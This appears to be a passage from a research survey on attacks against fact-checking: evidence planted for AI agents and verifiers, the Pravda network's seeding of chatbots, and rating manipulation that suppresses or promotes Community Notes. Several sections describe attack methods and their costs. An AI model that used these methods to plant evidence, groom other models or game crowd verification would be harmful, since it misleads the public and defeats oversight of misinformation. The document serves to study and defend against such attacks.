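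Bi and colleagues also tested how ten newer AI agents respond to fake product pages placed among 72,039 real ones in a controlled collection. In cases where the agent saw a planted brand, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended it 29.7% of the time when the pages only praised it, and 51.6% when they also included invented certifications, reports and user feedback. A prompt urging caution lowered these figures to 17.2% and 33.3%. The same prompt made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, which still recommended the brand in 33.3% and 42.9% of cases. The results suggest that planted evidence can still influence stronger models once they find it, although the agents were recommending products rather than checking claims.

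Source credibility could make a large difference on well-covered topics. The passages in the ADMIT experiment did not show who had published them, so the verifier had no way to prefer a health agency to an anonymous blog. Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend that verifiers compare independent sources and weigh their reliability, as journalists do.

Splitting a claim into sub-questions may weaken this protection. Health agencies dominate search results about whether antibiotics cure flu, but few discuss how quickly one brand of amoxicillin relieves a fever. If the verifier searches for something that narrow, the seller's page may be the only one with an answer. Whether that answer changes the verdict depends on how much weight the verifier gives it relative to the better-sourced answers to its other sub-questions.

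## The Pravda network: chatbots questioned in users' own words

Unlike the laboratory attackers, the operators of the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, can't place their articles directly in the collection that a verifier searches. A chatbot finds the articles only if search engines rank the pages and strangers ask about the topics they cover.

### What the network is and what its operators want

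Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, in February 2024. Deutsche Welle's *Fact check* (2025) reports that Viginum found at least 193 of its sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Viginum, TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs it. The sites only republish, in dozens of languages, material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials, often under names that sound like local news outlets.

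The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) puts the 2025 total at 6.3 million articles, which repeated 115 false claims.

Few people read the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the operators were probably writing for machines and called the tactic *LLM grooming*, which means flooding the web with a narrative so that language models will repeat it. NewsGuard treats this aim as confirmed, but its evidence is circumstantial: the low readership, the huge output, the operators' use of search engine optimization, and a speech by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, about changing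 "worldwide AI" with Russian narratives. The network spreads Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard offers no evidence that he runs it.

At least one other Russian organisation has this aim. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. The agency planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany alone, to influence search results and chatbots. This makes the grooming theory more plausible but doesn't settle what TigerWeb intends.

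Pages like these can influence a chatbot in two ways. Developers may include them in training data, in which case the model could repeat a claim without citing anything. The chatbot may also find them in a live search, which requires the pages to rank well, and links from other sites can help. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how Wikipedia contributors cited Pravda pages as sources. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a nonprofit that audits algorithms, told Marchl and colleagues that even articles exposing the network could raise its sites' search rankings.

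### NewsGuard's three ways of asking

NewsGuard asks chatbots about each false claim in three ways. The *innocent* prompt is neutral, as in "Do antibiotics cure the flu?" The *leading* prompt assumes the claim is true, as in "Why do antibiotics cure the flu so quickly?" The *malign* prompt asks the chatbot to produce misinformation, for example by writing a news story that reports the claim as fact.

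In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard put 15 claims from the Pravda network to ten chatbots, which gave 450 answers. About 34% repeated the false claim, 18% didn't give a verdict and 48% debunked it. NewsGuard counted an answer as false even if the chatbot added a warning. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles that spread the claims, so the 34% doesn't measure the network's own influence. The count of links misses some of that influence because two of the chatbots never cite sources, but the network also copies claims from other sites, where a chatbot could have found them.

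NewsGuard did not publish the results for each type of prompt, but it later told Deutsche Welle that neutral and leading prompts had produced wrong answers in around 16% of all cases. If that means 16% of the 300 answers to these prompts, then about 69% of the answers to malign prompts were false. If it means 16% of all 450 answers, then 24% of the answers to neutral and leading prompts were false, as were 53% of the answers to malign prompts. Either way, malign prompts produced more than half of the false answers.

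A person who writes a malign prompt already knows what the answer should say, so these results show how readily a chatbot writes propaganda, not how well it checks claims. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends leading and malign prompts because real people use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but not to average the results with those for questions from people who want to know the truth.

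Two audits from April 2026 at least partly separate the results. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) tested claims about the war in Iran that Russian, Iranian or Chinese networks had spread. Marchl and colleagues tested the free version of Anthropic's Claude on pro-Kremlin and pro-Iran claims. The table shows how many answers repeated the false claim.

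| Chatbot and claims | Innocent | Leading | Innocent and leading combined | Malign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Chat, Iran war, in English | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| Le Chat, Iran war, in French | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude, pro-Kremlin | not reported | not reported | 3 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude, pro-Iran | not reported | not reported | 4 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

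Claude cited Russian state-affiliated media in all three of its false answers to typical users about pro-Kremlin claims. Marchl and colleagues describe this as a sharp increase from the previous year, when Claude cited such sources in only 4% of similar cases, but three answers are weak evidence of a trend. Even if the 20 prompts were independent, 3 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%.

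A larger test gave more favorable results. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time, but it doesn't compare the results for neutral and leading questions. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

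NPR also checked ordinary search results, counting a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

### Why another study found only 5%

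In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested NewsGuard's conclusion (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They put 13 English questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

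The rates in these audits differ partly because each audit measures something different:

| Audit | Questions | Answers | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Innocent, leading and malign | 450 | False claims, even with a warning | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Neutral, requiring "yes" or "no" | 416 | Answers that confirm a false claim | 5% |
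| NPR, July 2026 | Neutral and leading | 180 | Anything short of a clear debunk | about 25% |

The choice of what to count can reverse a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that false answers about the news rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, NewsGuard's broader failure rate, which also counts answers without a verdict, fell from 49% to 35%. Chatbots had stopped declining to answer, and some of the answers they now gave were false. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts the share of false answers at a little over 28% by that month.

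Results for the Pravda network are just as easy to misread, because published failure rates don't all count the same answers. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24% on the network's claims, counting answers without a verdict as failures. The March rate was 52% when counted the same way, and 34% when those answers were left out of the failures. The failure rate therefore fell by more than half, although the two audits may have used different claims.

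Question types and counting rules don't fully explain the gap between 34% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues adapted five of their questions from NewsGuard's audit, and those five produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers in the study came from those questions, the rate would be 13%, still below either estimate for NewsGuard's innocent and leading prompts. The choice of chatbots probably matters too, since Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and NewsGuard tested six chatbots that the other study left out.

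Timing may also matter, because NewsGuard published its report in early March 2025, about six weeks before Alyukov and colleagues ran their test. Anyone who searched for one of these claims in April could find an article explaining why it was false. NewsGuard says that chatbots start citing debunks once they exist, so later replications tend to give different results. A November 2025 article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a quick test of two of NewsGuard's prompts, in which ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers.

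### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, which are gaps in reliable coverage. Planted evidence also did the most damage in such gaps in laboratory tests. Golebiewski and boyd described data voids as a problem for search engines in 2019, and they affect any chatbot that relies on search.

The pattern of citations supports this explanation. Three of the 13 questions covered well-known narratives, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of their 96 answers cited a Pravda site. Five questions closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon-supervised biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of their 160 answers cited the network. The NewsGuard questions accounted for the other 14 citations. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations, so the results also depend heavily on how one product chooses its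 sources.

The evidence about false answers is weaker. Gemini gave most of them but never cited a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search the web, so some false answers may not have come from a search at all. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out hallucination, but they argue against it because several chatbots supported the same false claims and none made up web addresses.

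They also present data voids as an alternative explanation to grooming, since a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. This is a reasonable argument about the operators' intentions, but for a threat model the two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids whether or not anyone planned it, and an attacker who invents a story also creates a void, as the inventors of the Apollo-9 fitness tracker did.

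Two examples show how little an attacker may need. Le Chat's only false answer to an innocent prompt in English was that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had bought a Boeing 747 to turn into a "doomsday plane". It cited a fake news site registered one day before the story appeared there. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, which are topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. That figure includes claims that are only contested, and it doesn't measure how often people ask about such topics.

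No audit has shown how many false answers the Pravda network itself causes. Researchers could measure this by asking the same questions with and without its sites in the search results. The Global Disinformation Index suggests a possible defence, a regularly updated list of sites to exclude, and testing such a list would provide this comparison. NewsGuard expects that blocking the network's sites wouldn't be enough, because the original sources would still carry the same claims.

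### How an attacker can shape other people's searches

An attacker who can't write the public's questions may still supply a word that people use in them. If the antibiotics seller calls the treatment the "amoxi-reset", a search for "amoxi-reset flu" may return only the seller's pages, while a search for "do antibiotics cure the flu" returns pages from health agencies. An invented term has no synonym, so people are likely to keep it when they retell the claim, and a verifier that doesn't recognize it will probably include it in its search query. A small part of *x* then survives both transmission and interpretation. Lawfare describes a similar process in Russian disinformation, in which specific terms spread across fringe sites until AI systems that summarize the web reinforce the false story.

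People who search for themselves can be misled in the same way. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes five experiments in which people judged whether news articles were true, with some encouraged to search online for evidence. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles. In one experiment, a browser extension recorded what people searched for and what they found. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources, and people who used an article's own headline or web address as their query were more likely to get such results.

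A user who copies a headline instead of retelling the claim leaves the attacker with more control over the wording. The search engine then looks for pages containing the attacker's exact words, and many of these may be copies of the same story. The Pravda network produces such copies in bulk. A person who searches for the underlying question, such as whether antibiotics work against viruses, is more likely to find a source unconnected to the attacker.

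### How much the user's phrasing changes the answer

The audit of Le Chat comes closest to isolating the effect of phrasing, because it tested the same claims with neutral questions and with leading questions that assumed the claims were true. In English, five of the ten claims got a false answer to the leading question but not the neutral one, and none showed the reverse. This suggests that neutral wording can help a great deal, at least with this chatbot. By contrast, NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi had told Deutsche Welle a year earlier that changing a prompt's wording hardly helps, because even innocent prompts sometimes produce misinformation.

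Leading questions particularly help the antibiotics seller. A customer who believes the post will ask how many days to take amoxicillin for the flu, not whether it cures the flu. The question about days presupposes the false claim, even though the seller chose none of its words. This assumption can survive retelling and translation that remove all of the seller's phrasing.

Chatbots can reject a false assumption, especially about a prominent event. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. In the NPR test, every chatbot that was asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery pointed out the mistake. Chatbots have plenty of evidence against a false premise about a well-covered event, so leading questions are probably most dangerous in a data void.

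The language of the question also matters, and the attacker doesn't choose that either. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, put ten pro-China claims to 11 chatbots. Innocent and leading prompts produced false answers 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Asked in English, Mistral's assistant found no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In Mandarin, it confirmed the story and cited Chinese state media. Alyukov and colleagues used only English, so their 5% figure may not hold for people who ask in languages with fewer reliable sources.

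Users who tag Grok under a post on X may write only a few words, leaving the attacker's text to supply the rest of the context. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini its own questions about viral claims and videos. Grok identified an old video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as footage from Tel Aviv during Iranian missile attacks. Errors like this don't show whether a different question would have produced a correct verdict. Testing that would require keeping the post the same and changing only the user's question.

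Asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again may also help. Caulfield told NPR that this usually gets a better response, though that is an expert's experience rather than an experimental result. Few customers who are happy with the first answer would think to ask.

The researchers wrote or adapted all the questions in the NewsGuard, NPR and Alyukov audits. Real users may ask vaguer questions, include personal details or paste in whole posts. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. Researchers could use this data to see how often people ask leading questions or use terms that an attacker invented, which would help them estimate how many users a campaign like this misleads.

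## Community Notes: attackers who control some of the raters

On X, the verifier can be a crowd instead of a program. Community Notes, which began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, lets volunteers write short notes correcting posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note, and it appears under the post only if "enough contributors from different points of view" find it helpful, according to X's help page. Meta has adopted X's open-source algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and TikTok and YouTube have tried similar programs.

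Suppose a volunteer adds a note to the antibiotics seller's post, pointing out that antibiotics do nothing against viruses. The post carries no warning unless the note wins enough support. The seller can therefore attack the judging step, *V*, by getting accounts to rate the note "not helpful", without having to convince anyone that the flu claim is true.

### How a note gets its score

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the algorithm. Four of them work on Community Notes. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the algorithm predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

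predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is a baseline, the general tendency of all raters to find notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's intercept, which is high for generous raters.
- *i*ₙ is the note's intercept, the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which typically corresponds to political orientation. If both are on the same side, their product raises the predicted rating.

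The algorithm infers all these values, including people's viewpoints, from past ratings. It chooses the values that make its predictions most accurate, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so if either a note's quality or a shared viewpoint could explain its support, the algorithm tends to attribute the support to the shared viewpoint.

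According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a note appears only if its intercept is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change until it locks two weeks after the note is created.

The table shows the calculation for three notes with 20 ratings each. The raters are neither generous nor harsh, and their viewpoints are 0.5 (side A) or −0.5 (side B). The baseline is 0.17, the value that *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took from X's real data. The calculation uses X's penalties and holds the raters' values fixed.

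| Ratings | Note's intercept | Note's viewpoint | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 "helpful" from side A | 0.31 | 0.77 | No |
| 10 "helpful" from side A, 10 "not helpful" from side B | 0.23 | 0.74 | No |
| 10 "helpful" from each side | 0.57 | 0.00 | Yes |

The first and third notes both have unanimous support, but only the third has it from both sides. Recruiting more people from side A wouldn't rescue the first note, because its intercept would never rise above 0.37, however many of them rated it helpful.

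The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that it works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note with *k* ratings passes only if its average rating, after subtracting the baseline, the raters' generosity and the effect of shared viewpoints, is at least

0.40 × (1 + 8.97/*k*)

This is 0.44 for a note with 100 ratings and 0.58 for one with 20. In the example, a "helpful" rating is worth at most 0.83, so even a note that everyone likes needs nine ratings.

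### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker controls some accounts but can't change how anyone else rates. X publishes the algorithm's code and, after 48 hours, all the ratings. The attacker can therefore run the algorithm and estimate how it scores raters and notes, but can't see the latest ratings. Few other attackers know this much about a verifier while controlling so little of its input.

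An attacker may aim to suppress an accurate note under a false post, which is a form of evasion and is what the seller needs. The attacker may instead aim to promote a misleading note under a true post, a form of sabotage.

### Suppressing accurate notes

Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters were "bad", meaning they rated notes down because the notes were helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. When bad raters targeted only notes from one side, about 20% were enough to suppress all the helpful notes on that side, and the other side's notes were largely unaffected. The threshold fell as low as 5% when the honest raters were polarized or chose notes according to viewpoint.

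X has a filter that excludes raters who often disagree with the final outcome. It removed most bad raters while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they had shifted the outcomes so far that the filter no longer flagged them as outliers.

The simulation scattered bad raters at random across all the notes, and a fifth of X's raters would be more than 200,000 accounts. But the seller cares about only one note. The notes that X displays have a median of 57 ratings, so 14 more accounts would make up about a fifth of the new total.

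The seller may need even less than that. In Laprevotte's simulated attacks on the core algorithm, a single established account suppressed 24.4% of the notes it targeted. Many notes pass so narrowly that one rating can matter. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the algorithm, the median displayed note has an intercept of 0.416. If such a note had 20 ratings, evenly balanced between the sides, one more "not helpful" rating from a rater in the middle would take it just below 0.40.

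These figures are somewhat uncertain because the reconstruction matches X's real decisions only moderately well. Since November 2025, X has also run a second scoring model that can display notes with fewer ratings, so a note that fails under the core algorithm may still appear.

People have tried to suppress real notes. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note on one of the channel's own X posts. The note had gained "helpful" status about three hours after it was proposed, and lost it about a day later. The reporters found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and one other. The timing suggests the request may have worked, but the article doesn't show how many subscribers complied. Notes also lose their status without any campaign, because the algorithm keeps updating as ratings arrive (Chuai, Lenzini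 and Pröllochs, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026).

A channel's subscribers probably share a viewpoint, which limits the damage they can do. The algorithm discounts one-sided opposition just as it discounts one-sided support. If ten people from side A rated down the third note in the table, its intercept would fall from 0.57 to 0.42, and the note would still pass. If five came from each side, the intercept would fall to 0.38, and the note would fail.

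### Promoting misleading notes

An attacker who wants to promote a note needs accounts that seem to disagree with one another. Selvam and colleagues studied how to fake consensus among such accounts. The accounts first rate ordinary notes the way people with various viewpoints would, so that the algorithm places them at different points on its viewpoint scale. They then all rate the target note as helpful. In a simulation, 100 accounts that had each rated 100 notes were spread between −0.4 and 0.4 on that scale.

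This would defeat the protection in the example. If three accounts at −0.4 rated the first note "helpful", its intercept would rise from 0.31 to 0.48 and its viewpoint would fall from 0.77 to 0.42, so it would meet both conditions. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, so the attacker would need a fourth account.

The researchers also calculated how many added ratings would lift real notes above the 0.40 threshold. Fewer than ten would be enough for 7.0% to 10.7% of notes with below-median intercepts, depending on how extreme the attacker's accounts could be. Among all notes below the threshold, the share was 27.2% to 31.6%. Many of those notes may be good ones that lack ratings, which makes the larger share less worrying. No note with an intercept below −0.05, the level at which X marks a note as not helpful, could cross the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings.

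Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note with ten accounts would cost about $30.50, almost all of it for phone plans, because X requires each account to have a verified number. They calculated this for the core algorithm without X's other safeguards, and assumed that nobody else would rate the note in the meantime. But a misleading note that appears in public attracts new raters, who may vote it back down.

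They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally *raise* a note's score. With the raters' values fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, plotted by viewpoint, and taking the line's height at zero as the score. Suppose everyone who liked a note has a viewpoint near −0.5. A low rating from someone at −1 tilts the line so that it is higher at zero, which raises the score.

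Promotion seems harder than suppression. In Laprevotte's simulations, five established accounts promoted 4.0% of their targets, while one account could suppress 24.4%.

### Defences that favor one side

X has added several safeguards to the core algorithm. It looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. After the work by Selvam and colleagues, it also began comparing each note's score with one based only on ratings that X had solicited from contributors. If the two differ too much, X doesn't display the note. The attacker can't choose which accounts X asks, so if X asked 1% of them, the attack would need about 100 times as many accounts.

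This last safeguard and the minimum number of "helpful" ratings from each side can only keep a note from appearing, so neither helps an accurate note that attackers have voted down. Such rules protect people who post true claims from misleading notes, but they don't make it harder for the antibiotics seller to suppress an accurate one.

Laprevotte proposes a rule that would make notes harder to suppress but easier to promote. It would display a note if the ratings behind it were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those behind five notes that X had already displayed, and if the note would survive one additional hostile rating. Added to the current system, the rule would cut the share of notes that one account can suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raise the share that five accounts can promote from 4.0% to 17.7%.

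Another approach is to give some raters more influence than others. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that X's core model treats all raters as equally informative after accounting for their viewpoints. A new rater also starts near the middle of the viewpoint scale and so looks neutral, and support from neutral raters counts most. Their model estimates how closely each rater's past ratings track the apparent quality of notes, and weights the rater accordingly. It needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy on high-traffic notes, and simulated coordinated attacks moved its scores substantially less.

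The theoretical argument for this protection covers only naive attackers. The accounts in the *Gaming Consensus* simulation give the ratings that the algorithm would predict for a real person. Those ratings depend partly on the quality of the note, so the accounts might earn a good reputation before the attack begins.

### AI programs that write notes

X began letting AI programs write notes in 2025, but people still rate them. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026, covers the seven months from September 2025 to March 2026:

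| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all notes | 7.4% | 92.6% |
| Notes that X displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Success rate among notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings spent per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

AI and human writers may choose different posts, so these figures don't prove that AI writes better notes about the same claims. But the volume of AI notes matters either way. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found in March 2026 that AI wrote a seven-day average of about 22.9% of the notes rated helpful.

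Adding more notes doesn't help if nobody rates them. AI-written notes take about as long to get a verdict as human-written ones (a median of 6.0 hours compared with 6.3), and most notes of both kinds never get one. An attacker who controls some raters can suppress an AI-written note in the same way as any other.

AI writers also bring back an older weakness, because they have to find evidence and attackers can plant it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a program that drafts notes about election rumors for DiResta to approve before submission. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, so the program has to wait for journalists or fact-checkers to publish the same information elsewhere. An attacker who plants false pages would have no reason to block the program. If a note cited such a page, the raters would have to notice that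 the source was bad.

DiResta also found that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. X therefore produces many of the notes that its own scoring algorithm evaluates, and a flaw in a system these writers share could affect many notes at once.

### What missing notes can and can't show

Two weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the vote. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), only 13 of the posts NewsGuard identified carried a note, which implies a sample of about 188. Elon Musk, X's owner, had advanced at least four of the false claims, and none of his posts had a note.

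This is strong evidence of poor coverage, at least for election claims, but not of an attack. Ordinary failures would produce the same result, such as nobody writing a note or too few people rating it. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every core condition except the required intercept, and 33.7% would have passed with enough additional ratings like those they already had. Notes also appear late, an average of 26 hours after the post.

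Honest raters may also disagree. DiResta describes a false rumor about rigged vote counting in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it. People and AI programs submitted notes, but none won enough support. A rule that requires agreement between opposing sides will often fail on the subjects that divide them most.

Raters can also skew the outcome without coordinating. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a shrinking group of very active users does a growing share of the rating, and that these users hold more extreme political views than X's users in general. Their ratings could keep an accurate note from appearing even if they all rated sincerely.

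Evidence of an attack would have to come from the ratings. Investigators could look for a burst of "not helpful" ratings soon after a call on Telegram, or for a group of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes the same way. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side, though the algorithm's estimates of which side a note belongs to can be unreliable.

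X's public data makes such checks possible, though it also helps attackers plan. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Meta's platforms in the month before the midterms, about a quarter of them political. But Meta publishes only the notes that succeeded, without the individual ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone suppressed the notes that failed.

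## How the cases compare and how to build a robustness test from them

The nine cases differ in how much of the path from post to verdict the attacker controls. In the table, "none" means the attacker can't change a step, and "indirect" means the attacker's wording can still influence it.

| Case | Wording, *x* | Transmission, *T* | Interpretation, *N* | Evidence, *E*, or judging, *V* | Feedback | Requirement on meaning |
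|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMOUFLAGE | Full | Text arrives unchanged | Indirect | None | "True" or "false", up to ten times | Same core claim |
| *DECEIVE-AFC* | Full | Text arrives unchanged | Indirect | None | None from the target; verdicts and reasons from a surrogate | Same factual content, with a looser final check |
| Persuasive rewording | Full | Text arrives unchanged | No such step | None | Blind: none. Oracle: scores for 15 versions | Same label |
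| FEVER 2.0 and *AtomEval* | Full | Text arrives unchanged | FEVER 2.0: indirect. *AtomEval*: no such step | None | FEVER 2.0: overall scores. *AtomEval*: none | FEVER 2.0: correct label. *AtomEval*: original false claim |
| Claims that other people edit | Original post only | None | None | None | None | The same fact-check must still apply |
| Verifiers that rewrite claims | Original post only | Text arrives unchanged | Indirect | None | None | The restatement must match the fact-checker's claim |
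| Planted evidence (Fact2Fiction) | None | Claim arrives unchanged | None, but the attacker predicts the sub-questions | Adds documents | Verdict and justification | The claim stays the same |
| Pravda network | None | None | None | Publishes pages but can't set their search rank | Answers from public chatbots | None, since users write the questions |
| Community Notes | None over the note | No such step | No such step | Some of the ratings | Public code, and ratings after 48 hours | None, since the note stays the same |

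Only the first four rows combine full control of the wording with guaranteed delivery. The main experiments on edited claims and claim normalisation involve no attacker. They measure the conditions that an attacker's text would face before it receives a verdict.

### Why similar success rates can mean different things

CAMOUFLAGE succeeded on 40.34% of the claims that Verifact had initially judged correctly, and Fact2Fiction succeeded on 42.4% against DEFAME with 1% planted documents. These figures don't show that the attacks are equally strong, because CAMOUFLAGE tried up to ten rewrites of each claim and needed only one to work, while Fact2Fiction didn't change the claim and added about eight documents to a saved collection.

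The studies also define success differently. CAMOUFLAGE counted "not enough information" as a wrong verdict when attacking ClaimBuster. The Fact2Fiction rates include only complete reversals, so they would count the same answer as a failure.

Sharing a target doesn't make two results comparable either. *DECEIVE-AFC* reports a 31.4% success rate against DEFAME, the same system that Fact2Fiction attacked. But the two studies used different claims, and Fact2Fiction's version of DEFAME searched saved documents instead of the live web.

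Some of the other results aren't rates of wrong verdicts and can't be converted into attack success rates. Magomere and colleagues measure how far the right fact-check falls in a ranking, and the CheckThat! task scores the overlap between two sentences. NewsGuard's audits count false answers whether or not a Pravda page caused them.

Comparisons are safest within a study that changes one thing at a time. Leite and colleagues compared persuasive rewording with neutral paraphrases, informal rewrites and translations into German and back, using the same claims and verifiers. This comparison is fair for the Blind attacker. The Oracle attacker, however, picks the best of 15 versions, while each baseline has only one, so a fair comparison would also let the attacker pick the best of 15 neutral paraphrases.

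### Justifying what the attacker may do

Research on image classifiers faced a similar problem earlier. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined more than fifty papers on defences, nearly all of which assumed that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would face that restriction and found none. Several papers described subtle changes to a stop sign that would fool a self-driving car, but a vandal could knock the sign over instead.

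They therefore ask researchers to justify each set of rules with at least one real system. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the match watchable, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping. A realistic rule here would require the attacker to preserve the content but allow visible changes.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish this attacker from one who may create any input that delivers a certain payload, as a spammer does. Most studies of claim attacks assume a content-preserving attacker, who is given a claim from a dataset and must keep it when rewriting. The antibiotics seller has more freedom, because any false claim that sells antibiotics will do. If "Antibiotics cure the flu" keeps attracting warnings, the seller can switch to claims about colds or sore throats. A test with fixed claims would miss that option, though it would suit a propagandist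 who needs people to believe one particular story.

Two of their checks are easy to apply to fact-checking. One is the *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits claims unchanged and hopes the system misjudges them. ICL, one of CAMOUFLAGE's targets, misjudged 28.8% of the claims before any attack, and the full attack raised that error rate by about 21.6 percentage points. Ordinary errors were therefore the larger problem, but an attack success rate excludes them.

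The other check looks for *hardness inversion*, where a system appears more robust against a strictly stronger attacker. This suggests that the stronger attack searched poorly. The CAMOUFLAGE results contain a small example. One version of the attack, which revised its instructions after seeing only the latest attempt, succeeded against ClaimBuster 93.05% of the time, while the version that never revised its instructions succeeded 95.02% of the time. The attacker with feedback should do at least as well, since it could always ignore the feedback. The gap is only about six claims, so it may be chance, but a larger one would call for a better attack before anyone trusted the result.

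A recent study of software agents gives a useful format for stating an attacker's limits. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested agents that choose between software packages after reading the publishers' own descriptions. The attacker is a publisher who adds one false sentence about a competitor, such as that its package is no longer maintained. In the main test without a defence, the agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 cases. Louck and colleagues list what this publisher can read, write and set in motion, how far the platform trusts the account, and what lies outside the publisher's control. The same list for the antibiotics seller might be:

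| | The antibiotics seller |
|---|---|
| Can read | Published fact-checks, health agencies' pages, and the labels on the seller's own posts |
| Can write | The seller's own posts and web pages |
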